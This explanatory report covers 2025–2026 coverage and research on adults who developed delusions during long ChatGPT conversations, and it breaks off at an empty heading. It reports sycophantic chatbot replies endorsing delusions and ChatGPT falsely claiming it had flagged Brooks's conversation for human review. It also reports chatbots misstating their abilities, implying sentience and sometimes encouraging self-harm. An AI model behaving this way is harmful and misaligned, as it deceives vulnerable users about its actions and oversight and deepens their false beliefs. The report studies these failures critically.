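# The Verge's reporting on ChatGPT and delusions in adult users

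## What The Verge reported and what "AI psychosis" means

During 2025, ChatGPT users, their relatives and journalists described adults who developed false beliefs during long conversations with the chatbot. Some thought they had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics or physics. Others thought they lived in a computer simulation, that the software contained a conscious being, or that someone was spying on them. Many cases involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT until its maker, OpenAI, replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and then restored it for paying users. People online began to call the pattern "AI psychosis".

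The Verge, an American technology news site, covered these accounts in articles, short posts and episodes of its podcast Decoder. Nearly all of its material came from other outlets, OpenAI or court papers. The exception was a change its staff noticed in the emails strangers sent them.

The accounts had been building up since the spring. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In May, Rolling Stone interviewed a teacher whose partner of seven years had fallen under the chatbot's influence within four or five weeks. "He would listen to the bot over me," she said, in the extract in FlowingData's *When AI chatbots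 affect real relationships* (2025). In June, the New York Times published a story by Kashmir Hill about an accountant, which Longreads (2025) excerpted. The science site Futurism published a report that month, for which it had interviewed spouses, friends, children and parents, according to the extract in Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots behave, describes such news reports as growing from a trickle to a flood that summer.

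### The terms

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. McGill University gives examples involving chatbots for several recognised kinds of delusion. A person with a delusion of persecution might believe that a foreign intelligence agency controls ChatGPT to spy on them. A person with a delusion of grandeur might believe that they have found a revolutionary scientific theory which the chatbot can help them finish.

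Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The clinician Glover (2025) stresses that it is a cluster of symptoms found across many conditions, not a single diagnosis. Drug use, trauma, lack of sleep, fever and schizophrenia can all cause it. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas. A person with mania can also become psychotic, and journalists often conflate the two.

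Sycophancy, by contrast, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI used the word more broadly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" along with flattery, and acknowledged that such behaviour could raise mental-health concerns. The broader meaning matters here because a chatbot may reinforce a frightened person's delusion without flattery, just by agreeing that the danger is real.

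"AI psychosis" is an informal label. No diagnostic manual lists it, so there are no agreed criteria for how heavy the chatbot use must be or whether an earlier illness rules a case out. Mental-health experts made this point to The Washington Post in August 2025, but they also considered the incidents real and worrying. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist, described chatbots reinforcing delusions that tend to be messianic, grandiose, religious or romantic. The Post's explainer, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, compared the phrase to "doomscrolling" and disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

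The label can also mislead in two ways. "Psychosis" may claim too much. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin explained in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that his team saw clear signs of delusional belief in the cases they analysed, but no hallucinations or disordered thought. "AI" suggests that chatbots are the cause. The psychotherapist Kevin Caridad told the Post that they probably do not create new conditions, though they may trigger one in a predisposed person. In this report, the term covers delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause.

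### Delusions, suicidal crises and the lawsuits

A person planning suicide may hold no false beliefs, and a person with a grandiose delusion may feel elated and have no wish to die. The chatbot's failure with a delusion is to affirm something untrue, whereas in a suicidal crisis it can respond dangerously to despair or to a request for methods even if every statement in the conversation is accurate.

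The best-known teenage case of 2025 was that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI. The Verge's short post *OpenAI announced what its new "parental controls" will look like* and Field's September article, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will stop talking about suicide with teens*, relate to that case rather than to delusions in adults.

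Fortune (2025) reported that two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (Silberling, 2025) reports that four of the suits concerned suicides and three concerned delusions, some of which ended in inpatient psychiatric care. The plaintiffs' lawyers grouped all seven under one name in Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025), adding "AI" to the name of a real diagnosis, delusional disorder. Counting all seven as cases of AI psychosis would more than double the number that the complaints present as delusions.

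### The Verge's coverage from April to August 2025

The Verge's early coverage treated GPT-4o's agreeableness as a personality flaw. In late April, Peters reported in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update* that OpenAI was withdrawing the update because, in Altman's words, it had made the chatbot "sycophant-y and annoying". The article, based on Altman's posts on X and a statement by OpenAI, does not mention delusions or mental health. Several weeks later, Richard Lawler briefly raised a more serious risk in *From ChatGPT to Gemini*, a feed that Lawler, Heath and colleagues wrote for the site. Lawler pointed to a Washington Post article about chatbots tuned for engagement, and to an experiment in which a chatbot advised a fictional recovering addict, created by researchers, to take methamphetamine.

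In the first week of August, Emma Roth's article *ChatGPT will 'better detect' mental distress after reports of it feeding people's delusions* covered a post that OpenAI had published on 4 August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The article reported OpenAI's promise to detect distress better, its new reminders to take a break, and a coming change to how ChatGPT answers questions about big personal decisions. It also quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

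Roth covered the evidence about users in one sentence, which said that multiple reports had highlighted stories from people whose loved ones, by their account, had gone through mental-health crises in which the chatbot "seemed to have an amplifying effect on their delusions". These accounts reached The Verge from relatives through other outlets' reporters, and Roth named no case and quoted no user, relative or clinician. Roth did carefully attribute the claim to the families, and the word "amplifying" allows for delusions that began before the conversations. OpenAI's post mentioned an overly agreeable update that the company had withdrawn earlier in the year. Roth added that this happened in April and that OpenAI had said at the time that sycophantic interactions could "cause distress". Roth also noted that YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Xbox already had similar break reminders.

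OpenAI admitted that its model had missed signs of delusion. It did not say that the model had fed or caused delusions, so it confirmed less than a quick reading of the headline might suggest. Its post also does not mention press coverage. Roth reasonably inferred the link between the reports and the announcement. Landymore's *Delusional Thinking*, at Futurism, made the same link and added that OpenAI had been answering questions about the subject with the same pasted statement for more than a month.

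Roth also left out two details that would have helped OpenAI. The company called the failures "rare", though it gave no figure, and said it was working with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate long conversations. Landymore quoted the word "rare". Roth wrote "in some instances", which has a little of the same meaning, but readers could not learn from it that OpenAI had made a claim about frequency, the claim most in need of checking.

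The Verge published two more items that month, both about cases that other outlets had reported. Lawler linked to a New York Times story on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery and began to doubt it after consulting Google's Gemini. On 14 August, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked OpenAI's Nick Turley about headlines from The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Atlantic.

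### The interview with Kashmir Hill

*How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), a 50-minute episode of The Verge's Decoder released on 18 September, was the fullest treatment. Hayden Field, the site's senior AI reporter and the episode's guest host, interviewed Hill, whose stories for The New York Times had publicized several of the adult cases. The reporting behind the episode came mostly from other outlets. Of the eight links in its reading list, five led to The New York Times, one to The Wall Street Journal, one to Bloomberg and one to Field's own Verge article about teenagers.

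Decoder added an account of how the cases had come to light. Hill said that strangers began writing to her in March 2025 about grand discoveries they had made with ChatGPT. One believed that technology billionaires were building bunkers because AI was about to end the world, and that he or she had a plan to prevent it. Hill, who covers privacy, had received odd emails for decades, but these differed because the writers said ChatGPT had told them to contact her.

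Hill wrote back to the users and began interviewing them. Their beliefs varied, but their conversations with ChatGPT had followed much the same course. ChatGPT would agree that the user had found something extraordinary. When the user asked what to do next, it would advise them to tell the world by contacting reporters, and would list names that included Hill's. Hill published her own account, *Why Is ChatGPT Telling People to Email Me?*, on 29 June 2025. The Decoder, a news site with no connection to The Verge's podcast, reported in *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* that ChatGPT had recommended her to users as "empathetic" and "grounded".

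Field had been getting such emails too. Months earlier, they had tended to be about people pursuing vital information and distrust of the government; by September, more of them were about sentient beings trapped inside chatbots. Field told Hill that she did not treat this as evidence of anything wider. The Verge went further in the episode's written introduction, stating that pretty much every technology reporter "has seen an uptick in the past year of people writing in", but it gave no count or survey to support the claim.

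Hill at first assumed that the people who wrote to her were mentally unwell, and was surprised that many seemed stable. She said they had no earlier problems as far as she knew. A reporter's interview is a weak test of that, and some readers found the published cases unconvincing. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected that the accountant in Hill's June story already had prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine, and had raised the idea of a simulated world himself. The cases described in the emails also varied widely in severity. Some people had spent one sleepless night with ChatGPT and, by the time Hill reached them, were no longer sure they believed its responses.

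### What a reporter's inbox can show

The emails are good evidence of a pattern. People with different beliefs, most of whom had presumably never met, described the same sequence of replies, and the obvious thing they had in common was the chatbot. OpenAI's leaders began receiving similar messages the same month Hill did. Coincidence or one person's imagination is unlikely to explain all of this.

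The messages Hill received cannot show how common the pattern is. To reach her, a user had to develop a belief that seemed worth announcing, ask ChatGPT what to do about it, receive her name and then write. This favours people who believe they have made a grand discovery. Someone who has come to fear reporters, wants to keep their love for a chatbot persona private, or is already in hospital is much less likely to write. People who had long conversations and came to no harm had no reason to write.

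Hill told Field that she had no exact count of the emails but that there were dozens. This isn't enough to estimate how many people were affected, because the emails don't show what share of them wrote to her. If she received 50 emails and one affected user in ten wrote, 500 people were affected; if one in a thousand wrote, the figure is 50,000. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so these figures would represent fewer than one user in a million and about one in 14,000, respectively.

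The rise in emails is hard to interpret for similar reasons. More people may have been developing delusions, but ChatGPT was also gaining users. If it had begun recommending journalists more readily, Hill would have received more emails even if the number of deluded users had stayed the same. Her articles may also have contributed by making her an obvious person to contact about strange experiences with chatbots.

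Hill told Field that she most wanted to find out next how many people were affected, and that part of the answer probably lay in the companies' own data. In October, OpenAI published an estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. By late November, reporters at The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had suffered crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relayed both figures. They are compatible because the reporters were looking for crises connected with the chatbot, while OpenAI was counting possible symptoms regardless of their cause.

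### The December lawsuit

In December, Roth reported in The Verge's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT put a 'target' on murdered woman* that the estate of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, had sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself in August after conversations in which, the estate alleges, ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he was under surveillance. The case involves both an adult's delusions and a suicide, which were mostly separate in the November suits, and it also involves harm to someone who was not the user.

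Roth's main source was the complaint, which the Associated Press covered on the same day in a story by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*. In an emailed statement, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to review the filings, but neither accepted nor disputed the estate's account. Lawyers choose the evidence in a complaint to help their client. Some of the material was public before they became involved, however, because Soelberg had, according to the complaint, posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT on YouTube.

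## What individual cases and clinical records show

Allan Brooks provided the fullest record of any adult whose delusions made the news in 2025. He gave The New York Times his entire conversation with ChatGPT and later let a former OpenAI safety researcher study it. Since then, doctors have described individual patients, and researchers have searched hospital records and collected other users' chat logs.

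### Allan Brooks

Brooks, 47, was a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after his son showed him a video about the number pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain it. He added speculative remarks about mathematics, which ChatGPT praised. Over the following days, the conversation produced a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption protecting the internet and he should warn the authorities. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who analysed the transcript for The New York Times, reported that he spent about 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days.

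Brooks had doubts throughout. According to Hill and Freedman, he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. When he asked whether he sounded crazy, it replied "not even remotely". He was looking for evidence against his belief, which people with fixed delusions seldom do, but he was asking the chatbot that had encouraged it.

He stopped believing the theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false. In the passage that Longreads excerpted, Hill and Freedman write that Gemini "came at it fresh" because it received the whole fantastical scenario in one message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. To test this, the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take over the original conversation at various points, and both continued much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's better answer was therefore probably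 due more to the fresh start than to a difference between the products.

Afterwards, according to Fortune, Brooks felt betrayed by the technology and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Clinicians have disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read part of the transcript for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. A therapist Brooks saw in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

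### Steven Adler's analysis of the transcript

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years before leaving in late 2024. With Brooks's permission, he reviewed more than a million words of the conversation with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) lists beliefs that went well beyond mathematics. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and had treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

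Adler found that ChatGPT made false claims to Brooks after he had recovered his judgement. When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, it replied that it was escalating the matter internally, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and cannot see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first sent him instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, the team sent a general message about chatbot errors.

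Adler also ran the transcript through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released in March 2025, two months before Brooks's crisis. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

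These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot that flatters everyone would also score highly. They do show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the pattern in Brooks's conversation. Adler's test does not show whether the company was running those tools on users' conversations at the time.

A transcript this complete is strong evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. It rules out that Brooks misremembered the replies or read encouragement into neutral ones. It is weaker evidence about his sleep, his cannabis use and his state of mind before May, and it cannot show what he would have done without a chatbot.

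### Alexander Taylor, Jacob Irwin and the November lawsuits

Two other men had conversations similar to Brooks's but different medical histories. Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old from Florida, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The New York Times reported that he had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before he fell in love with a persona he called Juliet and came to believe OpenAI had killed her. In April 2025 he ran at police officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Adler describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the man thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

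Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, is autistic but had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, according to The Wall Street Journal. He asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it told him the theory was sound. He went into hospital twice that May with manic episodes.

Given his diagnoses, Taylor would probably have had further episodes eventually, whatever software he used, but the diagnoses don't explain why trouble came after years of uneventful use. The absence of a diagnosis for Irwin and Brooks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because mania often first appears in adults who have never seen a psychiatrist.

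Brooks and Irwin are plaintiffs in two of the three delusion suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025. The plaintiff in the third, Hannah Madden of North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT, which she had first used for work, sent her spiritual messages and encouraged her to leave her job. Irwin alleges that he spent 63 days in inpatient care between May and August, considerably longer than the press had reported in July. The complaints also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

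The suicide suits and delusion suits overlap somewhat. In one of the four suicide suits, the family of Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old from Oregon, alleges that he became convinced ChatGPT was sentient and had a psychotic break before his death. All of these are the plaintiffs' claims. An outsider can check Brooks's claims against the transcript, but Madden's account rests much more heavily on the complaint.

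### The UCSF case report and Keith Sakata's patients

Doctors can supply the medical history that reporters usually lack. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the first detailed case reports, about a 26-year-old woman they call Ms. A. She was a medical professional who understood how language models work, and she had no previous history of psychosis or mania.

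Ms. A began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

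Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

She had several risk factors. Her records listed depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant. She had barely slept, and she described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her family had a history of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder but not of psychosis.

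After Ms. A's discharge, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

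Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that its role may have been coincidental. But after reviewing the earlier chat logs, they believed that ChatGPT had helped the first delusions to form and was not just what they were about, as a television or radio might be. Both readings are reasonable. The relapse doesn't show which is right, because the stimulant, the lost sleep and the chatbot use all returned together, and the patient was no longer taking the antipsychotic. A belief may also return more easily than it first formed.

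Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, has seen more patients but published less about each. Briefly's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*, a summary of a WIRED article, reports that Sakata counted a dozen cases in 2025 that needed hospital treatment and in which AI had "played a significant role". Some of the patients had recently lost a job, used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder. Sakata also spoke to families, roommates and outpatient clinicians. In several cases, symptoms seemed to intensify within a few days of heavy AI use, whereas a first psychotic episode more often develops over months.

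Sakata sees patients' psychosis as less "A.I.-induced than A.I.-assisted", as Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* puts it. He compares the illness to *folie à deux*, in which two people with early delusions reinforce each other's beliefs. The patient already has the beginnings of a delusion, and an agreeable chatbot validates and expands it.

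Twelve patients at one institution show that psychiatrists were seeing the pattern in practice. Like the emails to reporters, these cases can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. Sakata and Pierre work at the same university, so Ms. A may be one of the twelve.

### The Vanderbilt hospital records

The largest search for such patients took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more people arriving with AI-related delusions. The study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026, and Dolan (2026) reported its results for the psychology news site PsyPost in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (Bergson and colleagues, 2026), describes the method.

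They searched electronic health records from December 2022 onwards for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records that had nothing to do with AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters then read the notes of the 73 patients who remained and sorted them into three groups:

- 28 patients whose psychosis the raters linked to using a chatbot;
- 17 patients who used chatbots with no apparent ill effect;
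- 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

The first group made up 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, of the 215,712 people who had received mental-health care at the centre, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

That denominator covers everyone treated for any mental-health problem. Many of them never used a chatbot and most had no psychosis, so 0.013% is neither the risk to a chatbot user nor the share of psychosis that involves AI. It is also probably an undercount. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean-language review of the study, notes that chatbot use doesn't appear in the records unless a clinician asks about it. Using only the 45 patients with documented chatbot use as the denominator would give 62%, which is misleading because clinicians have much more reason to record chatbot use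 when it seems to be causing trouble.

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 people whom chatbots appeared to have harmed. That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt figure, but the comparison is rough because the Danish researchers also counted self-harm and worsening eating disorders.

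Bergson and colleagues' main finding was that 17 of the 28 patients, or 61%, were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had AI-themed delusions but no known chatbot use and 18% of those who used chatbots without apparent harm. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will supply at any hour.

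The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had triggered symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis in only three. In most first episodes, then, they thought that the illness had begun before the chatbot made it worse. They used a scheme that the psychiatrist John Torous explains in Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), which calls these two roles amplifier and catalyst. The scheme also classifies a chatbot as a co-author if it develops a narrative with the user that encourages risky acts, and as an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

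This is the best available clinical evidence on cause, but it depends on notes that clinicians wrote for other purposes. The raters had to infer from those notes whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first. Nobody has clinically validated their rating system. Torous thinks it is possible that chatbots act as a catalyst, but very hard to prove.

The researchers also noticed that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the suspicion that GPT-4o's sycophancy was to blame. However, more than half of the study period fell after the release, and growing use and press coverage could have raised both the case count and the number of emails to reporters. The keyword "ChatGPT" identified the patient in only 54% of the cases.

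### The chat logs of 19 users

Hospital notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs that include the chatbot's messages. The logs came from 19 people and contain 391,562 messages in total. Participants came through a survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Among chats where the model was known, 81% were with GPT-4o and about 12% with GPT-5.

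The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes to every message, with the three previous messages as context. As a check, human readers coded 560 messages, and the model's coding matched the majority of readers 78% of the time.

Agreement varied widely between codes, so some results are more trustworthy than others. For six codes, the table gives the average rate across participants and the number of flagged messages in the check that most human readers agreed fit the code.

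| What the message does | Share of messages | Flags that readers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misstates its own abilities | 37% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
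| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is well supported, but the figure for grand significance, which sounds the most damning, is probably much too high. Even the better-supported rates describe only these 19 people. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of untroubled users, so GPT-4o may also have affirmed people in 65% of its messages in ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes.

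The chatbot responded inconsistently to dangerous messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two rates, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts. Only two participants sent more than four of these violent messages, so either rate may largely reflect a few conversations.

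Some of the study's participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find participants. The study confirms in detail what the reporters described, but it should not count as an independent sample of cases.

### Cause and worsening

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, used a statistical model of the 19 users' logs to test whether users influenced the chatbot, the chatbot influenced users, or both. If the chatbot only echoed delusions that were already fully formed, its messages should not help predict what users wrote next. In the model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. After *t* further turns, the remaining influence is β × e^(−λ*t*), where β is the initial strength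 and λ is the rate of decay.

They estimated β at 5.68 and λ at 1.51 for the user's influence on the chatbot, and at 1.25 and 0.86 for the chatbot's influence on the user. A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost vanished within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after two or three turns it was the larger of the two. Over whole conversations, the strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, so once ChatGPT had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A version of the statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much worse.

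This is evidence against the idea that the chatbots only echoed their users. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the chatbots caused delusions. Their method shows that one series of messages helps to predict another, but something outside the logs could cause both. For example, a user entering a manic episode might write more provocative messages, get wilder replies and then become more deluded because of the mania.

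Lost sleep is also hard to separate from ChatGPT use as an explanation for what happened to Ms. A, because she spent one of her sleepless nights talking to the chatbot. A chatbot could contribute to an illness by keeping someone awake, even if all its replies were sensible.

To estimate the risk to an average user, researchers would have to follow a large group of chatbot users, including many heavy users who stay well, and compare them with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. No study described here did that. Some people develop psychosis every year for reasons unrelated to AI. Because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, some of them will fall ill during a long conversation by coincidence, and researchers can't identify those cases from a transcript or a series of patients.

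Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show more reliably whether symptoms appeared before or after the chatbot began to encourage them. Such a study would include only patients, so the risk to other users would remain unknown.

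## OpenAI's figures and its changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI can search far more conversations than any hospital or journalist, and it controls how ChatGPT responds. In August 2025 it began adding more safeguards for people in distress, and in October it published an estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis. Most of the evidence that the safeguards work also comes from OpenAI.

### Break reminders and long conversations

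On 4 August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders for all users. During a long session, users see a pop-up question about whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the pop-up appeared, or whether people who saw it stopped chatting.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI's safety researchers had thought of such reminders months earlier, after a study of heavy users that the company ran with an MIT lab and published in March. Some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the proposal lapsed until reports of severe effects on users emerged. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but a user who believes they are about to save the world has little reason not to click "Keep chatting".

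In August, OpenAI was still only planning to detect distress. Earlier in the year, its investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but The New York Times reports that they were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The more than 90 physicians advising the company helped it judge long conversations, but did not help it monitor or treat users.

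On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help. It admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give a dangerous answer many messages later. This weakness also matters for delusions, which in cases such as Allan Brooks's grew over very long conversations.

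The post also said that ChatGPT could mishandle mania because OpenAI had concentrated on acute self-harm. If a user said that two nights without sleep had made them invincible and able to drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. OpenAI promised a GPT-5 update that would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest, and released it on 3 October.

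### Routing to other models

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon switch to a reasoning model when it detected acute distress, even if the user had selected another model. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and ChatGPT already had a router that chose between them and fast chat models. OpenAI justified the change by saying that reasoning models had followed its safety rules more consistently in tests. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* cited both the Raine family's lawsuit and the killing of Suzanne Adams by her adult son as background to the plan.

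OpenAI began testing the router in late September, and GPT-4o users objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system judged each message separately, switched models only temporarily, and would tell users which model was active if they asked. By late October, OpenAI was sending messages that showed signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it said now handled them as well as the reasoning model, according to BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*.

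Routing covers adults, but it probably has two weaknesses. A person with a grandiose delusion may seem delighted, so a system designed to detect acute distress could miss them. A model that takes over partway through a conversation may also continue in the same direction, as Gemini and Claude did when reporters had them take over Brooks's conversation. Those models had no special training for this, so the models OpenAI chose might do better. In its announcements, OpenAI does not separate the effect of routing from that of its other changes.

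### Parental controls and the expert council

OpenAI added parental controls in response to the death of the teenager Adam Raine. The Verge's *OpenAI will add parental controls for ChatGPT following teen’s death* reports that the company first responded to coverage of the death with a brief statement of condolence. It announced its plans for the controls after a backlash, on the day Raine's family sued.

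OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice, image generation and its memory of earlier chats. Linked teenage accounts also receive less sexual and violent content. If the system detects possible signs that the teenager is considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parent if they find signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms.

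The Verge's launch story, *OpenAI’s parental controls are out*, reported that parents cannot read the conversations and that teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, though the parent will be told. In August 2026, OpenAI included parental controls in a separate version of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

None of these measures protects adults. A relative of Brooks or Jacob Irwin could not have used the controls to limit his hours on ChatGPT or receive an alert.

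The expert council has a wider remit but cannot impose changes. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October, describes a group of researchers who advise on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, while OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. Individual members had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the council has eight members and cites a criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that none specialised in suicide prevention.

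The council has opposed OpenAI at least once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that in January 2026 the council's members unanimously objected to a planned "Adult Mode". They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. Their objection doesn't show that the council's advice has made delusions less likely.

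### The estimate of 560,000 people

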